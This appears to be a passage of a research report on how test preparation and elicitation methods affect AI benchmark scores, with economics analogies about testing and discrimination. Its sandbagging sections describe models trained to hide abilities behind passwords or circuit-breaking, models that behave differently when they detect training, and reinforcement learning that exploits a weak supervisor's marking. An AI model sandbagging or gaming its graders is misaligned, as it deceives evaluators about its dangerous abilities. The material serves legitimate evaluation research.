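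The comparison holds computing constant, so it does not mean that AI stopped improving. A newer model that used ten times as much computing would still be better after fine-tuning. A company that wants to use a model without fine-tuning should prefer the newer one because it has greater readiness, even if its ability is the same.

Adding seven points to every older model's MMLU score would have been an inadequate correction, because the models had lost different numbers of points. Fine-tuning moved them by an average of 4.8 places in the ranking, and by as many as 16.

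### Knowledge and the form of the question

Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU seems to come from skill at multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found almost no lead on ARC and HellaSwag, tests of science and common sense, when they used the standard scoring method. This method calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options, and counts the most probable answer as its choice.

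When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on multiple-choice questions reduced both leads to about a point. Scoring MMLU without listing the options also reduced the newer models' lead, from 7 points to less than 1. So the newer models probably had little more knowledge than the older ones, but they were better at picking the correct option from a list.

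Psychologists who study children call this kind of obstacle an auxiliary task demand. A child may understand a story but fail a test about it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applied the idea to 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. To test grammar, for example, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also asked the model directly which sentence was more grammatical, a test that requires it to understand the question as well as the grammar.

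Models generally did worse with the more demanding method, and smaller models lost more. This difference between small and large models was statistically significant for grammar, word prediction and number puzzles, but not for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia models mostly didn't show the pattern. Partly trained versions of one model also showed their abilities earlier in training under the less demanding method.

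These models are several generations old, and current ones easily understand such a question. But the finding is another reason not to apply one average correction to every model.

### Agreement between rankings

If preparation distorts benchmark scores, it should also make model rankings differ between benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They then tested each of the 1,464 resulting models on questions it had not seen. They call this method train-before-test.

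They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose one benchmark ranks three models A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B. Both rankings put A above B and A above C, but they differ on the order of B and C, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and opposite rankings have a tau of −1.

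Fine-tuning raised the average tau between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked on average 24% of pairs of models in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards. Tau among the math benchmarks was only slightly above the overall average before fine-tuning, at 0.55, but rose to 0.84.

Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less work than fine-tuning, raised the average to 0.61. This gain was more than a third of the gain from fine-tuning.

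### Model potential

Zhang and colleagues interpret the new rankings as a measure of model potential, or what a model can achieve after adaptation. This is close to what this report calls ability. They argue that if fine-tuning only added a different skill for each benchmark, there would be little reason to expect the rankings to converge.

Before the fine-tuning, the models were also tested on how well they predicted text written in 2025, after all of them had come out. Among base models, this ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. The fine-tuning therefore can't have created the order, since the models' predictions of ordinary text already showed it. The agreement was weaker, at 0.51, for models whose developers had already trained them to follow instructions. That training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse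 at predicting ordinary text.

However, much of the agreement comes from differences in model size. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any fair test will rank the largest above the smallest. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size.

| Parameters | Average tau without fine-tuning | Average tau with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
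| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Fine-tuning increased agreement in every group, so size can't explain the whole improvement. But among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two benchmarks still agreed on only about 64% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. People usually choose between models that are fairly close, and for those choices "potential" is a much less reliable guide than the overall figure suggests.

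The choice of benchmarks may also favor the method. Zhang and colleagues started with 37 and dropped 13. They removed seven that took too much computing or were too hard for small models, five on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve after fine-tuning, and one whose original ranking ran opposite to nearly all the others. Each decision had reasonable grounds, but removing benchmarks on which fine-tuning often failed makes the method look more dependable than it is.

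The study also does not show what would happen with the most capable models, which are far larger than 14 billion parameters. Some companies make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and many newer benchmarks have no training questions.

### Teaching a skill or revealing one

Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already had or teach it a new one. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't show which happened. A model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start with the same score, and both can improve with training.

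Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to draw the line at what a model could practically produce beforehand, given a realistic number of attempts. Making such answers more common is elicitation, and bringing new ones within reach is creation. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, a penalty often keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

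new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Each right answer's weight is then multiplied by about 22,000. If the model was right 1% of the time, it will now be right more than 99% of the time. If it was right once in a billion attempts, it will be right about once in 45,000. The first model improves spectacularly without gaining anything that a hundred attempts could not have found.

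Fine-tuning on written examples has no such limit if the examples contain something new, such as solutions by a stronger model. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' examples for MMLU were mostly reading-comprehension questions. These could teach a model to choose between options but not much law or medicine, so most of the improvement on MMLU was probably elicitation. It is less clear that the improvement from the 600,000 math problems was elicitation, because working through that many would teach a person a good deal of math.

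Donoway and colleagues propose measuring the difference by how much useful information the model absorbs from training. For each training example, they take the model's prediction error before it learns from that example and subtract the trained model's average error on new questions. They then add up the results.

Suppose a model's error starts 2 bits above its final level and falls steadily. If it reaches that level after 10 examples, it has absorbed about 10 bits, but if it needs 10,000 examples, it has absorbed about 10,000. Learning an answer format tends to produce a short period of improvement at the start, whereas learning a new skill usually takes more data. The distinction also matters for safety, because an attacker with little money may be able to bring out a hidden ability but not teach the model one it lacks.

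Neither study of equal fine-tuning made this measurement. It is also unclear how much fine-tuning is enough. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning let weaker models beat chance, and that more examples extended this to still weaker models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues saw the same on MMLU. Without fine-tuning, models began to beat chance at about 1.3 × 10²² computing operations. Fine-tuning on 16,000 examples lowered this threshold to 1.1 × 10²¹, and 64,000 examples lowered it to half that.

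Their causal argument assumes that the benefit of such training eventually levels off and that they gave every model enough to reach that point. The older models caught up on MMLU and GSM8K, which supports the assumption, but not on two harder benchmarks. The newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH. MMLU Pro offers ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant, so the same fine-tuning is not equally good preparation for every test.

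### Preparing a model without a training set

The choice of examples can matter as much as the number. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small math model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

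Their alternative, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, in most cases needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question and earns a reward when it answers correctly in the right format. It then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, attempting each one 32 times and earning a reward for whichever answer is most common. If 14 of the 32 answers are "12" and no other answer is as common, the model learns to give "12" more often, whether or not it is right.

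To check whether training on the test questions inflates scores, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. Changing the single starting question changed the score by less than a point. On GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, compared with 32 times for fine-tuning on a large training set.

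The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice math test, also rose from 0.58 to 0.91. This isn't directly comparable with the Kendall's tau of 0.76 in the larger study, because it is a different measure and covers only two benchmarks.

The method also shrank some gains reported in earlier research. Several groups had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reason better, and in published results their versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. The gap nearly vanished after the original and these versions all received the same fine-tuning before the test. In a similar comparison, a Llama model's published MATH500 score was 0.6%, against 50% for a fine-tuned version. After the same preparation, the original scored 41% and the fine-tuned version 46%. The 0.6% score almost certainly reflects a problem with the format or the prompt, since the model reached 41% with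 so little help.

One fine-tuned model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It had learned from the answers of a much stronger model, which fits Li and Liu's view that new skills come from new information. Majority voting gives a model no information about which answers are right, so gains from it are better evidence of a hidden ability than gains from a large set of worked solutions. They are not proof, because the model may still learn something new, as a student can when practising without an answer key.

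Wang and Heckel also tried a medical benchmark that has no training set. Each question asks the model to choose between four diagnoses. For practice, they used one labelled case of each diagnosis. Gemma-3-1B improved from 22%, worse than guessing, to 42%, and MedGemma-3-4B from 69% to 86%. Two Qwen3 models reached roughly the accuracy of human doctors. Practice raised all these scores, but large differences between the models remained.

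The first stage was essential here. Without it, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers, because a unanimous wrong answer earns the full reward. Majority voting also doesn't suit programming, where two correct programs may look different. The researchers have not tried it on tasks in which a model acts over many steps, which include many tests for dangerous abilities, such as simulated network attacks.

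### From a ranking to a classification

Equal preparation makes rankings more consistent and removes some leads that came from one developer's choice of training data. This helps a company pick a model to adapt. It would also help a college with a fixed number of places, where admission depends on how a student ranks against the others.

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends on its score, not its rank. Suppose the threshold is 60%, and model A scores 50% and model B scores 40%. If equal fine-tuning raises them to 52% and 57%, their order changes but both remain below the threshold. If it raises them to 65% and 55%, their order stays the same but A is now above the threshold. Kendall's tau would change in the first case but not in the second, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Even if every model gained 20 points and several crossed the threshold, tau would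 stay the same.

Equal fine-tuning may also be too little, since someone who wants to misuse one model can spend much more time on it than an evaluator who fine-tunes every model the same way. Comparing that model with others does not show how far its score would rise with the extra work.

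## Whether elicitation recovers abilities known to be present

If fine-tuning raises a model's score from 30% to 50%, the testers know that 30% was too low, but they still can't tell whether the model's ability is 51% or 95%. To measure what a method misses, researchers need a model whose ability they know but which does not show it in ordinary testing. Several groups have built such models and calculated

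share recovered = (score after elicitation − ordinary score) / (known ability − ordinary score)

For example, a model might score 25% in ordinary testing and 85% under conditions that bring out its ability. A method that raises its score to 70% recovers 45 of the 60 hidden points, or 75%.

Much of this research began with the worry that a model might underperform on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. The same experiment can also test methods for eliciting abilities that stay hidden for more ordinary reasons.

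### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to give good answers when a prompt contained a password and to copy the answers of a much weaker model when it didn't. The password doesn't help with the task, so a higher score with it shows that the model already had the ability. The researchers then tried to bring out the ability without the password.

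On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition math, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise. Training on one area of math also recovered performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

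Poor examples were a bigger obstacle than a shortage of examples. When the example solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but stayed below their known ability, no matter how many solutions they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude model, which makes a low score in those tests less reassuring.

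They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can supply a good solution but someone can recognise one. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the locked model's weak answers were sometimes right. It worked less well on competition math, because the locked model rarely got a problem right and so had few correct answers to learn from.

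### The Elicitation Game

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of elicitation methods. It tested them on password-locked models and on a new kind made harder to unlock by circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability of both kinds of model. Activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it runs, failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever testers can do it, and their results suggested that combining methods helps.

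Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, retested four of these models. All four were versions of Mistral, two built from its base model and two from a version that follows instructions. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer. The fine-tuning method is LoRA, which takes little compute and trains a small addition to the model.

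| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruction-following | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Random noise added to the model | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are accuracies, not shares of the ability recovered, but they show how unevenly the methods work. Prefilling worked on three of the models but left the fourth no more accurate than guessing.

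Fine-tuning did surprisingly badly on the two locked models, possibly because it used only a few examples, whereas multiple-choice questions had needed hundreds in the earlier study. Niyigaba and colleagues got steadier results by training only the parts of the model whose activity had changed most when it hid its ability, which brought both locked models to 52%.

Fine-tuning did much better in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). Across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions.

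Le and colleagues also found a way to make steering work. The earlier experiment had added a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity. Le and colleagues instead summarized this activity as a single number and set that number to the value it has when the model sees the password. In one small Qwen model, the number was −28 without the password and +68 with it. Accuracy stayed low until the number had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose steeply. Steering that moved the number only to zero would have seemed to fail completely.

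Their version recovered 94% to 101% on the eleven models. On the locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it recovered 99% and 94% for the two Mistral models but only 44% for a Gemma model. So the first result for steering depended partly on how the testers had applied it.

Circuit-broken models remained difficult. Le and colleagues built their own, and no method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19%. This conflicts with the original result, and the outcome probably depends on how each group trained its model. On the released circuit-broken model, steering seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the letter the model chose. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

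### Larger models

Niyigaba and colleagues also tested four larger models, which they had instructed to answer wrongly. The table shows the models' accuracy on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

| Model | No elicitation | Five worked examples | Prefilling | Fine-tuning (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24 | 16 | 31 | 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 73 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 51 | 42 | 60 |
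| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 20 | 28 | 74 |

Of the three methods, only fine-tuning raised every model's score substantially, but on Qwen3-32B it did worse than either kind of prompting. Its results varied by around 11 points from run to run on both Qwen3-32B and Llama. A team that tried one method once could easily have missed most of a model's ability.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) password-locked two versions of Llama-3.3-70B so that they scored below their ability unless given a password. The lock affected one version, Cedar, on many tests and the other, Oak, only on capture-the-flag exercises. For each test, the researchers trained the locked model repeatedly on a stronger model's solution to one task. This always raised Cedar's score above the one it achieved with its password.

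Oak's score on the capture-the-flag exercises rose by 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so about 22 points must have come from something other than unlocking the hidden ability. Some unlocked models also improved by about 10 points on difficult science or reasoning questions after seeing a single solution. A large rise after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that an ability had been locked.

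### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Success sets a lower bound on ability, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, because a best score is the highest score from the methods that testers have tried. Trying another method can raise it but never lower it. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws in one security benchmark. A later team gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the original 5% was not an upper bound on its ability.

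Even a lower bound applies only to the kind of task in the test. Taylor and colleagues found that a model could score close to 100% at tic-tac-toe after seeing one winning game. Their computer opponent always played the same way, so the model could win every time by repeating the moves from that game. Its score therefore showed only that it could copy a game, which takes much less skill than playing one.

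Experiments on locked models can help set an upper bound on a new model's ability, but only by analogy. Suppose a method has recovered at least 80% of the hidden points in every locked model tested so far. Testers use it on a new model, whose score rises from 30% to 34%. If the new model resembles the locked ones, at most 5 points were hidden (4 ÷ 0.8), and its ability is no higher than 35%. But if the method recovers only 10% of the hidden points in this model, the same rise to 34% means that 40 points were hidden and its ability is 70%.

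### Misuse by people and unexpected behaviour in use

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an analysis from an AI safety research organisation, separates two purposes of elicitation.

In an evaluation for misuse, the testers stand in for a person who wants to misuse the model, so they need to be better than that person at drawing out its abilities. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try this and would probably be more skilled. That team could not match everyone who might work on a model after its developer had published it for download. If the developer keeps control of the model, testers can repeat the evaluation as published techniques improve.

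Barnett and Thiergart add that testers may have advantages an attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if the attacker steals the model.

The other purpose is to cover the case where a model behaves differently in use than in the test. Here the testers have no rival whose skills they can compare with their own. If everyone has forgotten a locked model's password, and no attacker can guess it or train the model to work without it, the hidden ability is useless for misuse. But the developer would still want to know whether something in millions of ordinary conversations might act like the password. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar point about AI systems that act on their own, which might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

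Most of the evidence from locked models concerns the second purpose. A misuser can also use tools, scaffolds and a large token budget, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that experiments like theirs do not measure what those would add.

### What an upper bound needs

Redwood Research argues that testers who use fine-tuning to account for hidden ability need to justify several assumptions before treating a low score as an upper bound on the model's ability.

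The training tasks must be representative, so that a model that underperforms on the test also underperforms in training, where the testers can correct it. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for the test. If the model underperforms on only one task and that task is in the test, the training will not help.

Taylor and colleagues trained one model, Cedar, on a single science question. Its score on the capture-the-flag exercises rose by 17 points, because it had been hiding its ability on both the science test and the exercises. Training a second model, Oak, on a reasoning question raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not raise its capture-the-flag score.

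The training must also reward the model for doing its best. Training on human examples may not do this, even when the humans are experts. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on a set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model that copied the humans might do worse than one that worked its own way. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can write examples for abilities beyond any human's.

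*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) gives a partial answer. It used weaker AI models to supply examples and mark answers when training models that hid their abilities. When the supervisor was only moderately weaker, fine-tuning on its answers recovered nearly all of the hidden ability. When it was much weaker, recovery required fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the trained models to exploit the supervisor's marking instead of solving the problems.

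With a very weak supervisor, the combination recovered 88% of the ability in math and 99% in science, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. When the models could tell training from real use, the figures dropped to 36% and 60%, so the training has to look like real use as well as cover the right tasks.

Finally, the testers need enough examples. One long solution may be enough for programming, but a multiple-choice test can require hundreds of answers, and expert solutions to dangerous tasks are expensive. Rare failures are especially hard to remove. If a model underperforms on one training task in a thousand, correcting the fault barely changes its average result, so training may not correct it. That could be serious if succeeding at any one of those tasks would be dangerous. Developers also cannot easily train a model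 on thousands of month-long projects.

### How closely artificial models resemble ordinary ones

An ordinary model, whose abilities are not locked behind a password, underperforms because it misreads the format, refuses the request, stops too early or lacks a suitable tool. Whether the results on locked models apply to it depends on how similar these obstacles are to a password lock.

Redwood Research gives a reason to think they are similar enough. "Stop refusing" and "stop holding back" are both simple changes, so a few examples should be enough to teach either, whatever caused the problem. Some ordinary models behave this way. For example, one Llama model's near-zero math score jumped after Wang and Heckel gave it a little practice.

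Greenblatt and colleagues checked whether locks are easy to remove only because researchers add them at the end of training. They trained very small models with the lock from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but the number was still small.

On the other hand, *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* (Basani, Tan and Li, 2026) found that implanted behaviour can be extremely fragile. A model that had learned to follow coded instructions hidden in its prompts did so 82% of the time, but only 8% of the time after fine-tuning on 500 examples of ordinary conversation. If locks are equally fragile, almost any fine-tuning would remove them, and the experiments would overstate how well fine-tuning works. But at least one lock was tougher, because training Oak on other tasks did not unlock its capture-the-flag ability.

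The way researchers build a test model also affects the results. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven techniques to train 61 small models to show unusual behaviour. The behaviour was harder to find with methods that examine a model's internals when the researchers had mixed it into the model's normal training than when they had added it afterwards, as most studies do. Similarly, Le and colleagues found that a steering direction taken from models instructed to answer wrongly recovered about 0% on password-locked models. Steering also needs a few examples of the model performing at its best, which testers of an ordinary model may not have. When Le and colleagues tried to work without the password entirely, recovery fell to about 28%.

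A locked model has also usually learned to do the task well only recently, so its good answers may be easier to recover than an ability that an ordinary model has rarely used. Most of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, math problems or short programs. They are good evidence that fine-tuning can remove a bad habit on such tasks, but they show little about a simulated network attack, where a model may fail because of one mistake among hundreds of steps.

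The "known ability" in these experiments is only the model's score with the password, not the most the model can do. Cedar exceeded that score after a single worked solution, so a method that recovers 100% of the known ability may still miss some of what a model can do.

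## Who invests in preparation and who gains from a low score

The testers in the experiments on locked models wanted to find the hidden ability, but people outside the laboratory may not try as hard. Preparation takes money and effort, and whoever decides how much to do usually has a stake in the score. A worker may not train if a better test result would barely raise their wage, and an AI developer may not want a high score on a test for dangerous abilities.

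### Unreliable tests and the return on effort

Phelps treated ability as fixed. Lundberg and Startz (1983), in *Private Discrimination and Social Intervention in Competitive Labor Markets*, let workers improve their skills before an employer tests them. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, set out the model as follows:

productivity = a + b × X

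cost of investing = c × X² / 2

best investment = r × b / c

Here X is the amount a worker invests, a is natural talent, b is how much each unit of investment adds to productivity, c determines how quickly the cost of investing rises, and r is again the reliability of the test. Employers pay what they estimate a worker will produce, and that estimate rises by only r points for each extra point on the test. A worker who invests one more unit therefore becomes b points more productive but earns only r × b more. Workers stop investing when another unit would cost more than that.

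Suppose b is 1, c is 0.1, and the reliabilities are 0.90 for one group and 0.643 for the other, as in the earlier example. Members of the first group invest 9 units and members of the second invest 6.4. The second group is therefore 2.6 points less productive on average, and earns that much less, although both groups started with the same talent. In this model, an unreliable test lowers a group's average pay because it discourages people from learning. Aigner and Cain had argued that an unreliable test need not lower average pay if employers hire everyone.

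By the same formula, a subsidy that covered 29% of the second group's costs would raise its investment to 9 units. But the test would still be unreliable, so investment would drop again when the subsidy ended. A more reliable test would have the same effect without continuing payments. If scores are unreliable because some people have never practised for the test, paying for practice could make the scores more accurate, which would also give people more reason to study.

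A government could also forbid employers from considering a worker's group. Emelianov and colleagues note that, in Lundberg and Startz's model, both groups then invest equally. In the example, if the groups are the same size and employers use one simple formula for all scores, the reliability is 0.75 and everyone invests 7.5 units, which is more than the second group invested before and less than the first did.

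These results assume that every worker gets a job at some wage. Emelianov and colleagues studied a contest for a limited number of places, which is closer to college admissions. They also let effort cost one group more than the other, as it might if poor students had to pay for a course that rich students got at school. When a place is valuable enough, the difference in costs determines which group is underrepresented, and the difference in noise no longer matters. If the most selective colleges fit this case, cheaper preparation would help poor students more than a more accurate test would. When a place is worth little, noise matters again, much as it does when candidates cannot change their ability.

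### Low expectations that come true

To explain inequality between groups, Lundberg and Startz had to assume that the test was less reliable for one of them. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, showed that employers' lower expectations of one group can be enough to make two groups unequal, even if both have the same talent, face the same costs and take an equally reliable test.

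In the simplest version of their model, workers want a promotion and are qualified for it only if they have invested in the necessary skills, at a cost that varies from person to person. Employers see a test result, which can be a pass, a fail or unclear. Suppose that workers' costs are spread evenly between zero and the value of the promotion. Suppose also that 30% of qualified workers pass and 70% get an unclear result, while 20% of unqualified workers get an unclear result and 80% fail. If an employer loses twice as much by promoting an unqualified worker as it gains by promoting a qualified one, it promotes anyone who is at least two-thirds likely to be qualified.

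What employers do about unclear results depends on what they already believe about the group, and either belief turns out to be correct.

| | Employers expect most of the group to be qualified | Employers expect few to be qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on an unclear result | Promote | Do not promote |
| Chance of promotion for a worker who invests | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of promotion for a worker who does not | 20% | 0% |
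| Share of workers who find it worthwhile to invest | 80% | 30% |
| Share of workers with unclear results who are qualified | 93% | 60% |

In the right-hand column, employers are right not to promote workers with unclear results, because only 60% of them are qualified, below the two-thirds needed to justify promotion. So few are qualified because workers know that an unclear result will not get them promoted. One employer cannot fix this by being more generous, since workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet.

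A rule that employers must promote both groups at the same rate sometimes solves the problem and sometimes makes it worse. Suppose the group that employers think well of makes up three-quarters of the workforce. Employers then lose least by leaving that group alone and promoting members of the other group who fail the test. Coate and Loury's formulas give an equilibrium in which employers promote 84% of each group, including three-quarters of the disadvantaged workers who fail. Because failing matters so little, only 20% of the disadvantaged group invest, down from 30%, which makes the employers' low opinion of them even more justified. Coate and Loury show that the rule is sure to work under other conditions, for example if the test is a poor measure of who has invested.

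They generally prefer to pay the workers. A bonus for each disadvantaged worker who wins a promotion makes investing more worthwhile, whatever standard employers set. In the example, a bonus worth a quarter of the promotion would raise the qualified share from 30% to 37.5%, just enough for employers to begin accepting unclear results. Once they do, 80% of the group would invest even without the bonus, so the government could phase it out. A bonus worth 10% of the promotion would raise the share only to 33%, and it would fall back to 30% when the payments stopped.

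Paying employers to promote disadvantaged workers is riskier. It leads them to lower the standard, and if the payment is larger than the loss from an unqualified worker, they will promote everyone and nobody will invest. Neither kind of payment works if employers promote no one from a group. A bonus for promotion is worthless to someone who has no chance of one, and Coate and Loury think a promotion quota may then be the only remedy.

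They add in a footnote that subsidising the investment itself would easily break the cycle, but they rule this out because a government cannot see how hard someone studies. This objection is weaker for test preparation, because a government can see whether a student has taken a tutoring course or sat a test.

The model shows that low expectations can sustain themselves, but not how often they do. Low-income students retake the SAT less often than rich ones. They would do so if they expected selective colleges to reject them anyway, but also if fees or a late first attempt kept them from retaking it.

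### Retakes that only some students can use

*Best vs. All* (Kannan, Niu and colleagues, 2021) isolates one advantage of money, the chance to retake a test. In the model, rich and poor students are equally talented, but rich students can take the test twice and poor students only once. The college wants strong students and cannot see who is rich.

Suppose 40% of students are strong, the test gives the right result 80% of the time, and half of all students can retake it. The table compares a college that looks only at each student's best score with one that requires students to report every score.

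| | Only the best score counts | Students report every score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong student, one attempt | 80% admitted | 80% admitted |
| Strong student, two attempts | 96% admitted | 80% admitted |
| Weak student, one attempt | 20% admitted | 20% admitted |
| Weak student, two attempts | 36% admitted | 20% admitted |
| Share of the admitted class who are strong | 68% | 73% |

When students report every score, the college ends up basing its decision on the first one alone. A strong student has an 80% chance of passing each time and a weak student has a 20% chance, so each has a 16% chance of failing first and then passing. The college therefore can't use a fail followed by a pass to tell them apart, and it rejects students with that record because most students are weak. A rich student who passes the first time can stop and look exactly like a poor student with one good score. The rule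 is fairer and more accurate, so the college has no reason to depart from it.

A subsidy that gave everyone a second attempt would also put rich and poor students on equal terms. But if the college still considered only each student's best score, the share of strong students in the class would fall to 64%, because more weak students would get a high score by luck.

Access to retakes is unequal, despite fee subsidies for low-income students. The ACT's own figures, which Kannan and colleagues cite, show that 62% of students with a parent educated beyond a bachelor's degree retake the test, compared with 36% of students whose parents did not attend college. However, in the model, a retake is only another random draw. In the study of SAT retakers described earlier, about half of the gain came from a better second performance. If a student did badly the first time because the test was unfamiliar,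 the second score is more accurate, and a college that ignored it would penalize the student for not having prepared.

### Why a college might prefer not to know

Test-optional admissions are puzzling from an economist's point of view, because a college that thinks test scores are unfair to poor students can require them and give them little weight, or judge them differently for different applicants. In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2024) report a result from their earlier work. If a college can use scores however it likes, and can commit in advance to how it will use them, then under a broad set of conditions it cannot gain by making them optional. This holds even if preparation is harder or more expensive for some students than others, or if scores differ between groups for reasons unrelated to ability.

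It does not hold if some students cannot take the test. In that case, Garg and colleagues found that dropping the test could help. Dessein and colleagues doubt that this matters much outside a pandemic, since 25 American states already required the SAT or ACT for high school graduation before 2020. The other states did not, and Hyman's findings suggest that access was a serious problem where the test was voluntary.

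Their own explanation is social pressure. Suppose a college wants good fencers more than the public thinks it should. If everyone submits scores, the public can see when the college admits a fencer with a low score over someone with a high one. The college can avoid this by announcing that it will treat a fencer's missing score as a very high one. Fencers then have no reason to send scores, and the public knows only that their scores are average as a group. If the public would accept an average fencer, the college can admit all of them without complaint.

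The public in this model knows that students with low scores are the most likely to withhold them, but it cannot tell which individual students it would have rejected. Hiding scores can also help a college that is stricter than the public wants. The college can reject students who send no score, and nobody can tell which of them the public would have admitted.

Other explanations are possible. Students may prefer colleges that do not require a test, and a college may look better in the rankings when only its high scorers report. A college may also be unable to stop its admissions officers from giving scores too much weight. Dessein and colleagues show that their explanation is consistent, but they do not measure how much of the trend it accounts for. They also show that a college can lose by going test-optional if it faces little social pressure and promises not to hold a missing score against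 anyone, and they relate this result to Dartmouth's return to testing.

### What an AI developer gains from a score

A developer on a public leaderboard has the same incentive to prepare as an ambitious applicant. A high score attracts customers and investors, so the developer has good reason to pay for the best scaffold, a large token budget and training on similar tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of model ability, warns that developers "can optimize for high performance on certain benchmarks" (quoted in *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026). METR said in 2025 that it expected the tasks in SWE-bench Verified to be much like those on which OpenAI had directly trained its coding model.

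If a model scores high on a test for dangerous abilities, its developer may have to delay the release, restrict who can use the model or build stronger safeguards. The developer therefore has less reason to work at drawing out the model's full abilities, just as an applicant who thought that a higher SAT score would lead to rejection would have less reason to hire a tutor.

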